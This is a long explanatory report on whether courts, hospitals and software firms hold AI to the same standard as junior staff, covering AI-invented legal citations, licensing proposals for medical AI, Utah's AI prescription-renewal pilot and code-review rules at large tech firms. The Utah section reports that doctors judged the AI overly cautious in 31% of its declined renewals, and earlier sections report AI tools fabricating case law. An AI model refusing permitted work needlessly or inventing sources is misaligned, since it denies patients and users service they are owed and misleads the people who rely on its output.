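The published cases also have no proper comparison group, because lawyers and researchers keep databases of AI-invented citations but nobody keeps a similar count of associates' mistakes that reached a judge. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) gives one database's figures for Canada, which are 7 decisions in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in the first half of 2026. Lawyers were at fault in only 19% of these, because most involved people representing themselves.

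The costs order in that headline is the clearest hint that lawyers may be penalized for using AI itself. A suspended Ontario lawyer, acting for himself, had filed papers that cited non-existent and irrelevant cases. The tribunal described his "irresponsible use of artificial intelligence" as an additional aggravating factor. But he hadn't checked the output, so the tribunal may have objected more to his irresponsibility than to his use of AI.

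### A very junior barrister

In the English case of *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a very junior barrister suspected of using AI cited five cases that did not exist while acting for a homeless man against the council. One judge ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. Two senior judges then considered whether she should face proceedings for contempt of court, which can lead to prison.

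She denied having used generative AI to find the cases. The judges thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. They decided that either was serious enough for contempt proceedings, so they did not need to establish who or what had invented the cases.

Nevertheless, the judges did not start contempt proceedings against the barrister. They noted that she was extremely junior and was working beyond her competence in difficult circumstances. She had already faced public criticism and a referral to her regulator. Contempt proceedings would also have raised questions about the people responsible for training her, supervising her and giving her work, which the judges thought such proceedings could not easily settle. They asked the barristers' regulator to look into the supervision, and referred the solicitor who had instructed her to his own regulator.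 They added that their leniency set no precedent.

The judges also wrote that a lawyer who relies on AI research has the same responsibility to check it as one who relies on the work of a trainee solicitor or a pupil barrister (a barrister in training). Of these rulings, this one comes closest to stating a single standard for juniors and AI assistants.

Responsibility for a mistake may be the same whether a person or an AI drafted the work, but only a human drafter can benefit from mitigation. The barrister's inexperience and the poor supervision she received counted in her favor, and they also directed some of the court's attention to her seniors. Nobody can plead that an AI assistant was new to the job. The Louisiana lawyer in the Mississippi case pleaded that she herself was new to AI's risks, having used her drafting tool for about six months. The judge rejected this, so inexperience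 with the software apparently doesn't reduce the blame as inexperience in the profession can.

### Invented cases and misread cases

Judges react much more strongly when a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist than when a lawyer misreads a real one. The wording of Rule 11 partly explains this. It allows lawyers to be wrong as long as their argument is not frivolous. Two careful lawyers can read the same decision differently, but nobody can base a reasonable argument on a decision that no court issued.

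An invented case also shows that nobody looked it up. According to the legal news site Above the Law, judges before AI usually gave lawyers the benefit of the doubt over a bad citation, because a lawyer might have misread the case or swapped two digits. A fictional case has no such innocent explanation. The only possible conclusion, according to the article, is that the lawyer did not read the document, whether it was prepared "by AI or another person".

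The Texas lawyer in Mississippi argued that the invented cases had done little harm because real cases supported the same points. The US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi gave her no credit for this. It quoted an Alabama judge who had called the same outcome "a stroke of pure luck" and warned that such credit would encourage lawyers who are already confident of their conclusions to skip checking their citations.

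The harsher reaction to cases invented by AI is mostly about the lawyer's failure to check them. An associate who invented a case would face at least as harsh a reaction, because it would look like fraud, but a court could direct most of its anger at the associate and might see the partner as partly deceived. If software invented the case, the user is the only person the court can punish.

A low overall error rate doesn't help the lawyer either. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes the *LeTennier* appeal, in which a lawyer's papers contained 23 fake citations and many misrepresentations. He told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court was not persuaded, especially because he had cited many of the fake cases after learning of the problem, and it fined him $5,000 for them. A partner might well accept that 10% of a first-year associate's citations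 need correction, but she would expect to correct them before filing.

Courts are much less likely to punish the kind of error in the limitation memo. The memo might cite real New York cases and quote them accurately, but apply the six-year period to a sale of goods. If the partner files a brief based on it, her opponent will point to the four-year period and the client will lose. The judge may see this as a bad argument rather than misconduct, but the client would lose far more than if the brief had stated the correct period and supported it with an invented case.

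Courts are strictest about the AI error that is easiest to find, which is citing a case that doesn't exist. *From Process to Evidence* describes a test by Liu and colleagues (2026) of systems that look for citation errors in legal briefs. The systems reliably found nonexistent cases, but not passages that misrepresented real ones. The paper also distinguishes errors that are visible in a draft from omissions, such as a controlling decision that the draft never mentions. To find an omission, a reviewer has to redo the research. The same is true of an associate's memo, although the reviewer can ask the associate where she looked.

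Judges do sometimes pursue the less obvious errors. The Kansas court sanctioned lawyers for misrepresenting legal authority as well as for fabricating it. Reason's *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI-Hallucination Errors Doesn't Entirely Satisfy Judge* describes a North Carolina case in which the court asked lawyers to explain mischaracterised rulings as well as invented cases and quotes. But the fabrications in both sets of filings may have led the judges to read the rest more suspiciously than they would have read a brief with only the less obvious errors.

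### What lawyers ask of AI tools

Lawyers who use AI tools want different levels of accuracy for different tasks. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who work or have worked in public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who can't afford one. All 17 wanted a human to verify AI output. Sixteen were eager to use AI to make sense of evidence, such as hours of police video in which little happens. They were more cautious about legal research, and one said that a tool used during a hearing would need near-perfect reliability, because a lawyer can't stop in the middle of an argument to check an answer.

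The interviewees often complained about errors that no citation search would reveal. One asked a commercial research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool gave a plausible answer and cited a real case, but misdescribed the case. More than half described current AI output as unhelpful or unreliable for their work. However, the sample is small, and most interviewees had not used AI professionally.

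Cheong and colleagues argue that telling lawyers to verify everything gives them little guidance. Checking the citations in a motion might take two hours, but checking whether AI found every important moment in 200 hours of video could take 200 hours. A defender with too many cases would not have watched all of the video anyway, so a tool that misses some important moments may still be an improvement. But a tool that invents one in a hundred of the cases it cites could still get her sanctioned.

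*From Process to Evidence* finds similar requests from New York's lawyers and courts in the state's rules, hearings and training materials. Legal educators tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate and whether that rate is acceptable. A guide for legal aid organisations recommends that they set their own baselines, including error rates. The paper proposes letting users set a separate error limit for each task, since an invented citation matters less in an exploratory memo than in a filed brief.

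Those limits might have to be very different. Suppose an AI assistant invents 1% of its citations, independently of one another. A brief with 30 citations then has a 26% chance of containing at least one invented case. In an internal memo, this may be only a nuisance, because the partner will look up the cases before using them. If she wanted to file the brief unchecked with a 95% chance that every case exists, the tool could invent no more than about one citation in 600. Even then, she would have failed to make a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11, so she can use a low error rate to decide where to look hardest, but she still has to look up the cases.

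Few lawyers have the figures needed to set such limits. The paper argues that New York has relied instead on procedures such as training and review requirements. Its example is the Mississippi case, where the Texas firm's policy required lawyers to verify the output but didn't specify how much checking that tool needed for that task. The example is weak because looking up the four invented cases would have taken a few minutes. The criticism would apply better to a policy on long contracts or video evidence.

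New York's courts treat AI more strictly than juniors in at least one respect. The court system's policy for its own judges and staff describes general-purpose AI as unsuitable for legal writing and research because it may produce false citations and analysis. Judges have long let recent law graduates draft for them, though those graduates also make mistakes. The policy may well be sensible, but it excludes general-purpose AI from this work without stating an error rate at which it would become acceptable.

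Courts do accept a measured error rate from software in one legal task, the search for relevant documents in large lawsuits. Each side may have to search millions of emails and files, and US courts have let lawyers use software for this for over a decade. Lawyers can check a sample by hand to estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found. Courts and lawyers accept that it will miss some, as human reviewers do. A legal memo is much harder to test this way, because it is a single piece of writing on a new question, and establishing the right answer can take as long as writing the memo.

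## Supervision of trainee doctors and of medical AI

Law firms mostly decide informally how closely to check an associate. Teaching hospitals have formal levels of supervision for residents, who are doctors in specialist training, and residents move through these levels as senior doctors come to trust them. Medical AI goes through a lot of testing before it reaches patients, but usually nothing like a residency. Several groups now want AI to earn its autonomy as residents do, and Utah is trying this with repeat prescriptions.

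### How residents earn autonomy

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits US residency programmes, distinguishes three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the senior doctor is present for the key parts of the work or follows them live by video. Under indirect supervision, she is immediately available to help but isn't watching. Under oversight, she reviews the work and gives feedback after the resident has cared for the patient.

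Many programmes decide how much supervision a resident needs by using entrustable professional activities, which are units of real work. The Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate introduced the idea in 2005. On his five-level scale, the trainee first observes, then does the task with a supervisor present, then with a supervisor within reach, then unsupervised, and finally supervises others. *Entrustment and Simulated Performance of Neurocritical Care Advanced Practice Providers*, a study at five US hospitals, describes the underlying decision as binary, because an assessor either trusts a learner with an activity or does not. The finer levels help with feedback and assessment.

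Reading an emergency brain scan for bleeding is a typical activity. A new radiology resident watches a senior radiologist read scans, then reads them with the senior beside her. Later she covers the night shift with a senior available by phone, and the emergency doctors act on her reading straight away. Another radiologist rereads the scans in the morning and corrects her report if necessary, which the ACGME calls oversight. Once qualified, she reads alone and eventually supervises residents. She may read brain scans on the night shift long before anyone lets her drain an abscess alone.

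Because a senior doctor rereads the residents' reports each morning, the department can keep a running count of errors, which few law firms have for their associates. It can record how often the senior changes a resident's report and how often the change would have altered the patient's treatment.

Supervisors judge more than accuracy. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, a guide for programmes that train medical physicists, includes among its criteria whether the trainee presents results honestly, admits mistakes and knows when to seek help. Knowing when to seek help can matter more than the error rate. Suppose one resident would misread 6 scans in 100 but phones a senior about 5 of those, while another would misread only 3 but never phones. If the senior gets every phoned case right, the first resident lets one mistake through and the second lets through three.

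How much autonomy a supervisor gives a resident depends on more than the resident's skill. *Beyond the Numbers*, a study of internship training, also lists the supervisor's general readiness to trust people, the setting, and the relationship between supervisor and resident. Equally skilled residents can therefore get different amounts of autonomy, so hospitals don't have one fixed standard for juniors with which to compare AI.

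### How a medical AI gets its role

The maker of a medical AI system first tests it on past cases whose answers are known. In the United States, the maker then usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a stated use, and most often gets it by showing that the system is about as safe and effective as a device already on the market. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks.

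A careful hospital then tests the system on its own patients, a step called local validation. The health economist Alon Bergman told Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, that this step should be non-negotiable. He cited the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, as evidence that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in a particular hospital's patients. After validation, the system normally gets a fixed role, such as moving suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue.

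A hospital can take an AI system cleared for one role and use it in another. Lenskjold and colleagues did this in Copenhagen when they let their knee X-ray system sort patients without immediate supervision. In the ACGME's terms, this was close to moving a resident from direct supervision to oversight. They had a local accuracy figure to support the move, but specialists did not check the system's decisions on new patients before anyone relied on them.

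### What each route leaves untested

AI systems are measured more than residents before they start work. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI with radiologists on emergency scans for bleeding in the head. The AI found 95.91% of the bleeds and the radiologists 98.91%. On scans without a bleed, the AI raised a false alarm 12.65% of the time and the radiologists 0.17%. No hospital has figures this precise for a resident before her first night shift, because producing them would take about 1,100 scans with bleeds.

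If one scan in 20 shows a bleed, these rates imply that about 7 in 10 of the AI's alarms are false. A department that judged the AI like a resident would not let it cover night shifts. But the radiologists found all 45 bleeds that the AI missed, and the AI found all 12 that the radiologists missed. The AI is therefore a poor replacement for a resident but potentially a very good second reader. A scale that runs from observer to supervisor doesn't capture this combination.

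A second reader helps only if the first reader looks again when the two disagree. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists, of whom 33 trusted the AI when it agreed with them and only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Their distrust may be reasonable, since only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. But a radiologist who learns to dismiss alarms will also dismiss some correct ones.

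Pre-market testing provides much less evidence about whether an AI system will flag the cases where it needs a doctor's help. A resident who sees a scan that does not fit the patient's symptoms can phone the ward and discover that someone scanned the wrong patient. Image software typically produces an answer for any scan it receives. Some systems pass uncertain cases to a doctor, but this only helps with the kinds of uncertainty their makers foresaw.

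Supervisors see a resident improve or struggle from week to week. Locked software stays the same, but a new scanner or a different mix of patients can still lower its accuracy, and nobody will notice unless the hospital keeps measuring it.

### Proposals to license AI like a clinician

Regulating medical AI as a device is harder to defend for language models, because they can attempt almost any clinical task. Bressman and colleagues therefore propose licensing AI much as states license clinicians. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* reproduces their comparison of the two. An AI system would pass an equivalent of national board exams, then complete a supervised pilot, or "residency", at accredited centres. Its licence would specify which tasks it could perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy, and regulators could put it on probation or revoke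 the licence. For high-risk tasks, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable. As the system gained autonomy, liability would move to its developer, much as a resident takes on more liability when she qualifies.

Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed its cases, and receive a time-limited licence for a defined role in that setting.

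This plan is stricter with AI than with humans in one respect, since about half of human candidates score below the median and most of them still become doctors. But exams are probably the wrong place to be strict. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, which also argues for trusting AI task by task, warns that a model can pass exam questions and still fail when it has to deal with local protocols or an ambiguous patient history. The supervised period should reveal such failures, but it lasts at least three years for human doctors in most specialties, and supervising an AI for a set number of patients could test it much less.

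Other proposals use levels of autonomy but have different rules for moving between them. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for AI agents in general, requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human decision before an agent gains autonomy in a skill. The software automatically removes that autonomy if quality falls. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) would allow AI, at most, to participate directly in clearly defined uses under continued supervision. The Cicero Institute, a think tank, also proposes graded autonomy, from L0 to L3, in its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026). But regulators would have to decide on a complete application within 90 days, and any rule restricting what AI may do would need a two-thirds majority of the board.

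The comparison with residents is weakest on scale. A hospital that promotes a resident too early endangers her patients, whereas a national licence could allow thousands of copies of the same software to work with less supervision at once. Regulators would also have to decide how much of the supervised period to repeat whenever a developer replaced the underlying model.

Some of the pressure for autonomous medical AI comes from the shortage of doctors. Bergman argues that AI under close supervision can't fill a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of available supervisors limits how much it can do. This is a good reason to want autonomous AI, but it doesn't show that any particular system is ready.

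### Utah's trial with repeat prescriptions

The most developed trial of staged autonomy is in Utah, where software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. State and federal law technically do not allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

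The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of doctors' review for prescription renewals by AI. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal after it has gone through, which is similar to oversight of a resident. In the third phase, they review a monthly sample of 5–10%. The AI can't start new treatments or renew controlled drugs, and it has to pass complicated cases to a doctor.

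Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor instead asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. The first or second doctor approved in 97% of cases.

The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor. A second doctor looked only at the cases that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. Doctronic's reviewers also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might have no way of knowing about it.

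But agreement with one doctor is an imperfect standard. The second doctor would have approved the renewal in about two-thirds of the cases that the first doctor questioned. Some of the AI's apparent errors are therefore cases on which two doctors would also disagree.

The trial does test whether the AI refers the right cases to a doctor. The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases, and the doctors thought it overly cautious in 31% of those. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can tune the system to approve more. Supervisors might similarly tell a resident who phones too often to handle more cases alone. But unless the company can distinguish the needless referrals from the rest, tuning will also remove some of the 69% that doctors considered appropriate.

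A second company, Legion, has to meet explicit thresholds for renewing psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall below the first threshold. The comparison is rough, because Doctronic covers a much wider range of drugs and the two companies may count disagreements differently.

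Even a perfect score in the first phase would leave a lot unknown about individual drugs and rare errors. Doctronic's list has 191 drugs, so 250 patients average little more than one per drug, and the less common drugs may have had none. Hospitals entrust residents with one activity at a time, but under the agreement the whole list moves from phase to phase together. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal per 1,000 and each patient had one renewal, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such mistake among the first 250 patients, and a 29% chance of seeing none in the first two phases combined.

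In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the programme only after the launch, and it worried that patients who renew prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill.

The board's worry may also apply to human doctors. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient, whereas the AI asks about side effects, new symptoms and other medicines each time. If so, objecting only to the AI's renewals would be a double standard, at least for patients whose doctors never ask. But a doctor who has treated someone for years may notice things a questionnaire misses, and nobody has yet compared the two.

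About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit. The trial was still in its first phase after seven months. Utah has been patient by this measure, but it has approved other systems without waiting for the results. In October 2026 it allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write first-time prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, describes three new pilots that could ultimately provide care plans and medicines without human review.

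### Checking a resident's note and an AI's note

Doctors also review the notes that AI scribes draft in ordinary consultations. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, lets a senior doctor sign a resident's note instead of writing her own, but she can normally bill for the visit only if she was present for its key part. This means she can compare the note with what she saw. A doctor who uses an AI scribe can do the same, because she held the conversation herself. In this respect, she is much better placed than the doctors who review Utah's renewals.

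The check becomes weaker when a resident uses the scribe. If the resident sees the patient alone and misses an invented symptom in the AI's draft, the senior doctor who later signs the note may miss it too, because she didn't hear the conversation. She has to rely on the resident's ability to check the draft, which is a different skill from taking a history. *From authoring to editing*, a training framework, suggests that trainees estimate how many of the errors in a draft they have caught, then compare that estimate with the actual number. It also recommends teaching them where scribes do worse, such as in consultations with several speakers or in a language other than English. A programme could treat checking AI notes as a separate entrustable activity and let residents do it unsupervised only after they have found enough planted errors.

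### Mock jurors and the doctor who overrules AI

Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers ask members of the public to judge invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the best-known experiment, by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues. In it, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one who missed a cancer. In both cases the patient or family sued. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

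| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist who missed the bleed much more harshly when the AI had found it than when there was no AI (p = 0.01). They were not significantly more lenient when the AI had missed it too. Participants who learned the AI's error rate judged the radiologist considerably less harshly in the bleed case. The differences in the cancer case were smaller and, with about 136 people per group, could easily be due to chance.

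Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they know it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the condition in which half of the AI's alarms were false. It fits less well when only 1% of the AI's all-clears were wrong, because that figure makes the AI look excellent. Participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed must be very hard to see if such a good system missed it too.

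How the radiologist works with the AI also affects the verdict. In an experiment described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people judged a radiologist who missed a bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty if he read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if he had also read it beforehand, although he reached the same wrong conclusion. Reading twice takes time, but it may also help patients, because the radiologist forms a view before the AI can influence it.

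Treatment decisions show a similar pattern. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

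Doctors who followed the AI's advice to give the standard dose scored 5.77, and those who rejected it and gave the larger dose scored 3.87. When the AI advised the larger dose, doctors who followed it scored 5.09, while those who gave the standard dose instead scored only 4.55, even though they had kept to normal practice.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German doctors. The doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than rejecting it, but the gap among Americans was 0.71 points, compared with 1.90 in the original experiment. When the AI recommended the larger dose, accepting and rejecting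 the advice scored about the same. So doctors appear to be penalized fairly reliably for overruling AI when they also depart from normal practice, but much less reliably when they keep to it.

These experiments suggest that people apply a stricter standard to doctors who overrule AI, not to the AI itself. Participants judged only the doctor. In the chemotherapy cases, they were most lenient when the AI's advice had harmed the patient, because the doctor had followed it.

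It is harder to say whether this is a double standard in favour of AI, because none of these experiments included a human adviser. Jurors might have been just as harsh on a senior radiologist who deleted the bleed from a resident's overnight report. The vignettes about missed bleeds also include only correct alarms. A radiologist who used the AI from the emergency scan study to read 1,000 scans, 50 of them with bleeds, would rightly overrule about 120 false alarms, and nobody would sue her over those. If she orders further tests after every alarm for fear of wrongly dismissing one, patients will bear the delay, the anxiety and much of the cost.

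In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided the fault for harm involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the organisation that deployed the system and the AI itself. A third of them assigned some fault to the AI. After the researchers explained that the AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, they often reassigned that fault to the user and the victim. If jurors in a malpractice case did the same, a doctor could have to pay for part of the software's mistake, and an injured patient could receive less compensation.

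## Review rules in software, consulting and AI companies

Courts and regulators tell lawyers and doctors who is responsible for a draft, but software companies mostly write their own review rules and record who follows them. An engineer or a coding agent (an AI assistant that writes code) submits a proposed change, called a pull request. People or programs comment on it and approve it, and then someone merges it into the product's code.

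### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious failures within a week, including one of about six hours in which customers could not check out. The Financial Times then reported that a briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors (carried by Ars Technica as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for changes they had made with AI.

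Amazon says the reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI are false. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times's finding that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted from the document before the meeting. Amazon's managers may have removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. Some coverage omitted the denial, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the rule as already in force.

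NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes another measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems. Engineers would need to get two reviews and document a change before deploying it. If these requirements apply to every change to those systems, they are compatible with Amazon's denial, because they depend on what a change could break rather than on whether AI helped write it.

The reported sign-off rule still matters because another firm could easily adopt it. Only a junior using AI would need the extra approval, while a junior working without AI and a senior engineer using it would both get the usual review. The same AI-written code would pass more easily under a senior engineer's name, so the rule would not be a judgment on AI code itself. It assumes that senior engineers notice the AI's mistakes before submitting a change and that juniors do not.

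That assumption may be right, but the rule might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon attributes to AI advice. To catch the mistake, a senior engineer would have had to know that the wiki was out of date. A junior who read the wiki without AI could have made the same mistake.

### What AI companies merge without a human reader

AI now generates 75% of new code at Google, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Formally, this matches the company's rule for its engineers, whose changes also need another person's approval.

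Anthropic has moved further from that rule. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical parts. For the rest, several AI reviewers each look for one kind of problem, and people check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes.

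A new AI reviewer at Anthropic starts in "shadow mode", where a person must approve its comments until it has earned trust, much like the supervised start of a medical residency. Staff also test it by trying to slip malicious changes past it, and few firms test new human reviewers so deliberately. Clinton estimates that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Human reviewers had presumably missed many of those bugs, but the checks would still have missed the other two-thirds.

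Anthropic advises its customers to require approval from the owners of each part of the code, and to make sure those owners are people. This is stricter than what Anthropic does itself, but a customer without Anthropic's monitoring may well need the stricter rule.

An OpenAI team has gone furthest in reducing human review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product with about a million lines of code, all written by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. People may review the agents' pull requests but don't have to, and the agents often merge their own. Lopopolo argues that when agents work much faster than people can read, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting for review holds up too much work. He adds that so few checks would be irresponsible in a slower environment.

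The product was a test version with hundreds of internal users, so its rules are weak evidence of how OpenAI treats code that millions of people depend on. The team also saved less time than it seems, because it spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up poor AI code until it handed much of that work to agents too.

### Meta's rules for interns and for AI

Meta has published its rules for people and for AI side by side. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which code changes can be merged without a human reading them first. Meta built it because reviewers could not keep up. In a year, the average change had roughly doubled in length and the number of changes per developer had risen by 51%, mostly because of AI agents.

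RADAR scores each change for risk and has a language model read it. The other conditions depend on the author. Much of Meta's AI-written code comes from "runbooks", prepared instructions for one type of job, such as removing unused code.

| Condition | AI runbook | Human author |
|---|---|---|
| Record or experience | 60 days with no production incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people | A suitable role and an on-call team; interns also need 60 days of employment |
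| Default risk limit | Safest 20% of changes, or safest 50% for approved runbooks with strong records | Safest 5% of changes |
| Daily limit | Yes | No |
| Human review | None, though a person can reject the change during a short delay | After release, or none if the change passes stricter checks |

Meta requires a stronger track record from AI than from interns. A runbook needs 60 days of good results, while an intern needs only 60 days at the company. But Meta accepts more risk from AI. A change with a risk score at the 15th percentile can go in without human review if it comes from an eligible runbook, while an engineer's change with the same score needs human review by default.

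This could be a double standard in AI's favour, since the score is supposed to measure how dangerous the change is. Meta can partly defend it, because an intern's next change could be almost anything, while a runbook repeats the same narrow job, so its record is good evidence about its next change. However, an experienced engineer with years of clean changes also starts with the 5% limit. The volume of AI code probably explains some of the difference, because Meta saves the most reviewing time on AI code.

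Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These figures do not compare AI with people, because RADAR also handles human-written changes and is designed to select safe ones. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, a flagged change would be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, whoever wrote it. The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%.

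Meta could test whether its different limits are justified by taking AI and human changes with the same risk score, releasing a random half of each without prior review, and comparing the faults that appear later.

### Who counts as the reviewer

Firms have to decide whether a person who asks an agent for a change can also count as its independent reviewer. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, addresses this for its coding agent in *Review output from Copilot*. In projects that require approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, so somebody else has to approve it.

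This rule is strict if Copilot is like a junior, because a senior engineer can normally approve work they assigned to a junior. If Copilot is a tool, the rule is the ordinary one that authors cannot approve their own work. Either way, two people are responsible for the change.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that organisations can now let an approval from Copilot's review feature count towards the number a pull request requires. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files.

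*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed public GitHub projects and found that 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent-written changes therefore get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

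The clearest trend Agarwal and colleagues found was a fall in the share of agent-written changes that developers merged without any human review. In mid-2025 the share was more than half. By early 2026 it was close to the figure for human-written changes, about 14%. Developers seem to have begun with a looser standard for agents and then moved towards the one they already had for people. Agarwal and colleagues caution that another study found the opposite among individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less as they got used to agents.

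Many of the reviewers are now AI systems too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares changes within the same projects. Among changes that received a review, a person took part in reviewing 42% of those made by agents and 47% of those made by humans. People alone reviewed 8% and 25%, a wider gap because this comparison leaves out reviews that involved both people and AI. All these figures miss people who read a change without leaving a comment.

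### Acceptance of agent-written changes

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that project maintainers accepted 83.8% of agent-written changes and 91.0% of human-written ones, with similar review times. Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that developers merged agent changes several times faster.

The gap is much wider in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which compares agent and human changes reviewed by the same maintainers. In five projects, maintainers merged 41% of the agent changes and 80% of the human ones. Almost all the agent changes came from one product, Devin. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent changes and 53% of the human changes. Maintainers merged nearly all the approved changes in both groups.

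These figures imply that about 29% of all human changes were merged without anyone else's approval, compared with about 8% of agent changes. More than half of the gap therefore comes from people who merged their own unapproved work. They have permission to change the project's code directly, so they are insiders. Comparing agents with juniors, who usually lack that permission, would probably show a smaller gap.

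Maintainers may also have good reasons to reject agents' changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier research in which most rejected agent changes had failed tests, duplicated other work or lost the reviewers' attention. Another study it cites found that reviewers closed most rejected agent changes without commenting on any specific line. A junior would normally get an explanation, but reviewers have less reason to teach an agent that starts each task afresh.

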